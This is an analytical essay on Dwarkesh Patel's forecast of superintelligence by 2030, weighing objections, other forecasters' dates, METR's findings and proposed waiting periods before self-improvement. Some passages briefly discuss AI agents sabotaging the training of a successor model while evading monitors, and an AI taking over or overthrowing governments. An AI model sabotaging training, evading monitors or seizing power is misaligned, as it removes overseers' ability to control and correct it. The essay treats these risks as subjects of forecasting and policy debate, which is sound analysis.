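Patel answers that he uses AI every day. He agrees with most of what Jim has noticed, since AIs do best in areas with plenty of verifiable proxies, such as well-defined coding tasks. By his figures, information technology is only 1% of the economy, and those tasks are a small part of it. Jim could be entirely right about his own work without contradicting the forecast, because Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research before it becomes good at ordinary jobs.

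Patel points out that GPT-6 is narrow by human standards, yet it does "basically everything way better than GPT-3". Six years of AI research improved models at nearly all tasks at once. If automated researchers make that much progress in one year, he expects models to improve across the board again, bringing a GPT-7 or GPT-8 to general human ability.

The history partly supports Patel. Many of GPT-6's gains carried over from one kind of work to another, and developers did not teach it each skill separately. But some of its breadth came from specialists and practice tasks that companies paid for, not from better algorithms. Automated researchers would struggle to replace what doctors and lawyers contributed.

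The same amount of progress also doesn't guarantee the same kind of result. After the move from GPT-3 to GPT-6, Patel still has no AI that can edit his videos. Another six years' worth of progress could produce AI that is even more impressive at mathematics but only somewhat better at editing videos.

Jim's objection still leaves Patel with a practical difficulty, because if Patel expects models to do ordinary jobs poorly until late in the compressed year, Jim's colleagues can't tell from their own work whether the forecast is on course. The next few models offer a better test. Rapid improvement at AI research with hardly any at office work would be evidence against the link between the two that Patel's forecast needs. His case would be much stronger if their office work improved nearly as fast, even from a low level.

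### Learning without practice

Reed's May 2026 essay develops Jim's doubt more systematically. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he thinks nobody gets good at most things without practising them, and that a company's data centre doesn't contain the problems AI would need to practise on.

Programming is an exception, in his view, because the internet includes the work itself, and a model trained on public code has seen millions of finished programs. For most other work, the text consists of descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that no website collects the work of raising a round of start-up funding the way GitHub collects code. He compares training a model on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His favourite example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can discuss persuasively but doesn't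 play very well.

Reed argues that better algorithms won't help when there is no data at all, although a common reply is that they will let models learn from much less. He also doubts that AI could invent its own practice tasks, because it wouldn't know whether success on them carried over to the real world. He says the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a popular test of software repair. Business is harder still to simulate, since nobody knows in advance what millions of customers will want.

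Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning. He doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This challenges Patel's forecast, which depends on automated researchers inventing such a method and recognising that it works.

Reed seems to go too far here. Researchers can test a learning method on games, unfamiliar programming languages, fields of mathematics and simulated experiments that the AI has never seen. A method that learned quickly in all of them would probably learn quickly elsewhere, just as people can learn tax law even though their brains evolved before taxes existed. AI companies can also learn from the work their models already do for customers, where customers agree to share it. Reed would welcome being right, and he tells readers to discount his argument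 for that reason.

He is more convincing about what happens after the invention. An AI that learns as well as a person still has to learn the job. Patel's definition of superintelligence includes matching the best trial lawyer and the best manager. Their feedback comes from trials that last months and decisions that take years to prove right or wrong. Thousands of copies of the AI could gain experience at the same time and pool it, as Patel imagined in 2025, but they couldn't make a trial or a product launch finish sooner.

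In his interview with Patel, Paul Christiano argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such an AI might not meet Patel's definition of superintelligence, because it could be dangerous and still be worse than the best person in some fields. To surpass people in those fields, AI may need to learn from work throughout the economy, as Patel previously expected. It would have time for some of this before 2030 if the compressed year ended in 2028, but hardly any if it ended in late 2029. Patel's earliest date, 2027, leaves almost no time for it, so to reach superintelligence by then, AI would have to master nearly every profession without much real-world practice.

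## The people he debated and their own forecasts

Patel says that debates "both on and off the podcast" helped change his mind, but he doesn't name the people involved in that passage. In the essay, he retells one private conversation in which Sholto Douglas explained how researchers could have invented the transformer sooner. There is only indirect evidence that particular podcast guests influenced him, based on the order of events and how closely their conversations resemble what he wrote afterwards.

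### Four conversations before the essay

Patel's November argument most closely resembles Ryan Greenblatt's. In their August debate, Greenblatt argued that AI could practise research on small experiments with clear scores. Patel was sceptical then, but made a similar case in November.

On 25 August Patel released his interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, which was mostly about money. OpenAI used to lose money serving GPT-4 to customers. Dylan Patel said that by the summer of 2026 a megawatt of computing capacity cost roughly $10–15 million, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. AI companies can therefore pay for more of their research out of revenue, and are less likely to be stopped by investors losing confidence. This supports the forecast indirectly, because a year of automated research would need many chips. The point about revenue has more in common with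 the policy proposal Dwarkesh Patel made in December than with his argument from mathematics.

On 11 September Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. The question seems to put the burden of proof on the sceptics, although he may only have wanted to hear their best objections. Beren Millidge named a persistent gap between practice tasks and real work.

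John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and said he had repeatedly seen the same cycle. A new model comes out and people think it is AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weakest abilities limit the work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, he said, because it still has worse judgment and can't check itself well enough. METR's finding two months later fits this account quite well, since a doubling of progress is a large gain but far less than a hundredfold one.

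Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the AI company Baseten, thought Patel's forecast depended on how far current methods fall short of the best learning algorithm a chip could run. If the gap is already small, even a million automated researchers would soon run out of improvements to find. For the forecast to hold, the gap must be large, and automated researchers must be able to find within about a year a way to close it.

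The most suggestive interview is with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems. Brown told Patel that reasoning models do better on almost any test when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Developers therefore run many agents at once. This wastes some effort because no single agent has all the information, and Brown admitted that researchers don't yet have very good science on how the method works with thousands of agents.

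Patel was surprised that 10,000 agents could work together so productively. He also suggested to Brown that spending more computation on today's models shows what ordinary models will be able to do in a few years. On this view, the Navier–Stokes search was also a preview of what a single future model might do alone. Part of the interview is about what progress in mathematics implies for automated AI research, which became the essay's central comparison.

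Patel released his interview with Brown on 17 September, around when he says he didn't yet believe his later forecast. But OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof nine days earlier, and Patel credits watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the work with helping change his mind. The interview and the proof were too close together for the dates to separate their effects on him. His episodes with Paul Christiano, and with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, came out after the essay, so they are more useful for comparing forecasts than for explaining his.

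### How his date compares

Patel's forecast is closer to the earliest published forecasts than to the latest. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, meaning systems powerful enough to overthrow the government. He recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He puts the risk of AI taking over within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

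Christiano's mechanism is much the same as Patel's. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he expects automation to raise both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into AI research. If the yearly chance stayed at one in three, which he doesn't claim, the cumulative chance would reach about 70% by the start of 2030 and 80% by the end. Someone who shares Christiano's view of the next year might therefore well give Patel's date.

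The AI Futures Project's timelines shortened abruptly. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected one in 2027.

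METR's report was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then tried several ways of turning this number into a date. They ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median arrival of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the feel for which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research led by AI gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

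These methods agree fairly well, but they draw largely on data from one company. Such a large surprise is also a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. METR would not be surprised if progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3 overall, with AI accounting for even less. In one calculation, the group assumes that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, so if the true November figure is in that range, there is little to explain.

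Mowshowitz thinks the group's forecast is slightly too aggressive. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Patel, November essay |
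| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown | Patel, 16 November episode |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that gives AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Patel, 27 November episode |
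| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion that gives AI more competent than any human expert | Around 20% before 2029 | Patel, 27 November episode |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel, 27 November episode |

Erdil's two rows show why the milestone matters. His 20% is for a particular route to superintelligence, and when speaking for himself he puts it at 10–20% over three years. He expects full automation in about 2040, a decade later than Patel's date for something similar.

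### Erdil's and Williams's doubts

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over whether automated research could produce an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips and data. Without such an explosion, AI would presumably keep improving as companies add chips and gather data from the real world, both of which take years to accumulate. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be quick progress, but far short of Patel's milestone.

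Erdil's median is now 2040, about 15 years earlier than the forecast Patel questioned in their 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years when models had come so far in two. Erdil replied that many people felt progress had been very fast and simply extended the trend lines. Erdil, the main sceptic among Patel's guests, has therefore moved his forecast by more years than Patel has, although changes in distant medians exaggerate changes in belief. In his notes to the November episode, Patel writes that the two men agreed more than he expected, and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

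The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, has a more general doubt. He argues that, before looking at the evidence, anyone should expect crazy things to happen rarely, and people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and could in principle do anything people can. But he suspects that self-improvement will be slower than these forecasters think, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual.

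This is a reasonable starting point, but it counts more against some claims than others. Williams discusses three claims together: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that it will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, which is good evidence against the third claim. Patel's forecast is about when superintelligence will exist, so it could come true even if offices and hospitals still looked much as they do now.

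Williams also points out that cautious forecasts of AI's abilities have a poor recent record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 held up surprisingly well. Williams concludes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them dispute the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction. Nathan Lambert has a different kind of doubt: he expects automated research to produce faster and cheaper versions of current models, but no general superintelligence.

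### Too late or too fast

Mowshowitz's complaint that people had updated their views late was partly about METR's report. He asked whether they had really needed three METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress, and what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find.

This applies only partly to Patel. He says he changed his mind during the three months before his essay, and METR's report came out in the last eight days of that period, so it can't have started the change. But much of his case was available earlier. Kokotajlo had described automated research leading to flexible learning in a June 2025 comment on an earlier essay of Patel's, and AI was solving open mathematical problems by the spring of 2026. Patel could answer that hundreds of results and a Millennium Prize problem are much stronger evidence than a few solved puzzles.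 That would justify a large change to his forecast in September, though perhaps not timelines as long as the ones he held in the spring.

Tadepalli has the opposite complaint, that people are updating their views too quickly and in one direction. When METR published its report, people posted about feeling physically ill. He points to evidence on the other side, such as Google DeepMind catching up. He had stopped counting it among the leading companies because he thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's better internal models would keep them ahead. Then its new Gemini models did extremely well on benchmarks. If help from internal AI mattered most, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up.

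DeepMind's recovery is only modest evidence against a speed-up. DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, as Tadepalli admits, and it may have recovered because it had more chips or better ideas. The recovery does make it less likely that one company's AI will soon give it a lead the others can't close. Mowshowitz shares some of Tadepalli's worry, since he thinks a few people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

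### Public release before self-improvement

Patel thinks governments should make AI companies slow down when one model starts to build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause but proposes limiting how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

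Patel supports this with an amendment, arguing in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) that the public should have the model during the wait. Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until users had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Anthropic, for example, could not use Mythos for its own AI research until Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, had been available to users for that long.

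He expects public use to expose problems with a model's behaviour, alert governments, keep power from concentrating in the leading company and make the race less intense. He would let companies take time to build safeguards before release. They could also make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work.

Without such a rule, Patel thinks companies will stop releasing their best models. Preparing a model for the public takes work that doesn't help internal research, and new models may become unpopular as they replace workers. He thinks AI is probably a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish. Outsiders could watch for that before superintelligence. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investor letter. According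 to the letter, Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from under a tenth between January and June, and over 70% of its computing power goes to training, experiments or this internal use.

Patel's main answer to people who consider the best models too dangerous to release is that building the next model is more dangerous. If a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch agents sabotaging the training of a successor. His point about monitors is persuasive, but he goes too far when he treats the problems of public release as a subset of the problems of self-improvement. A model that faithfully does whatever its user wants could be safe if only a few trusted researchers use it, but dangerous if millions of people do.

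AdamYedidia found the essay convincing overall but doubted that a trouble-free public release would provide much evidence that a model was safe to use for self-improvement. Patel's exception adds to this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, 90 days of public use won't show how the model behaves when it does that research. The rule would also give companies a reason to hurry their safeguards, since the 90 days start only when the model is released.

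### What a wait would do to a 2030 date

Forecasters expect Amodei's version to cause delays that are short compared with the uncertainty in Patel's forecast. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar result for superintelligence, but they use the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation.

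The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. That gap would widen during the year of rapid progress Patel expects. At six times the old pace, a model 90 days out of date would be missing a year and a half of ordinary progress.

At the slow end of Patel's range, the year of compressed progress ends in late 2029. A delay of four or five months would move that to the spring of 2030, which would miss the forecast only if "by 2030" means by the start of the year. At the fast end, the same delay would probably delay superintelligence past 2027.

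Patel's amendment would cause a longer delay, because preparing a model for release comes before the 90 days. If preparation took another three months, companies would wait about 180 days each time. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait causes a delay of 37 days and a 60-day wait causes one of 126 days. Extending that pattern to a 180-day wait gives a delay of roughly ten months. The slow end of Patel's range would then fall in the autumn of 2030, leaving almost no time before his forecast's deadline.

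So far Anthropic has promised only the 14-day version, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even a month's delay would be smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast that names only a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. If governments managed that, superintelligence would not arrive by Patel's date, even if he is right about what automated researchers could do.
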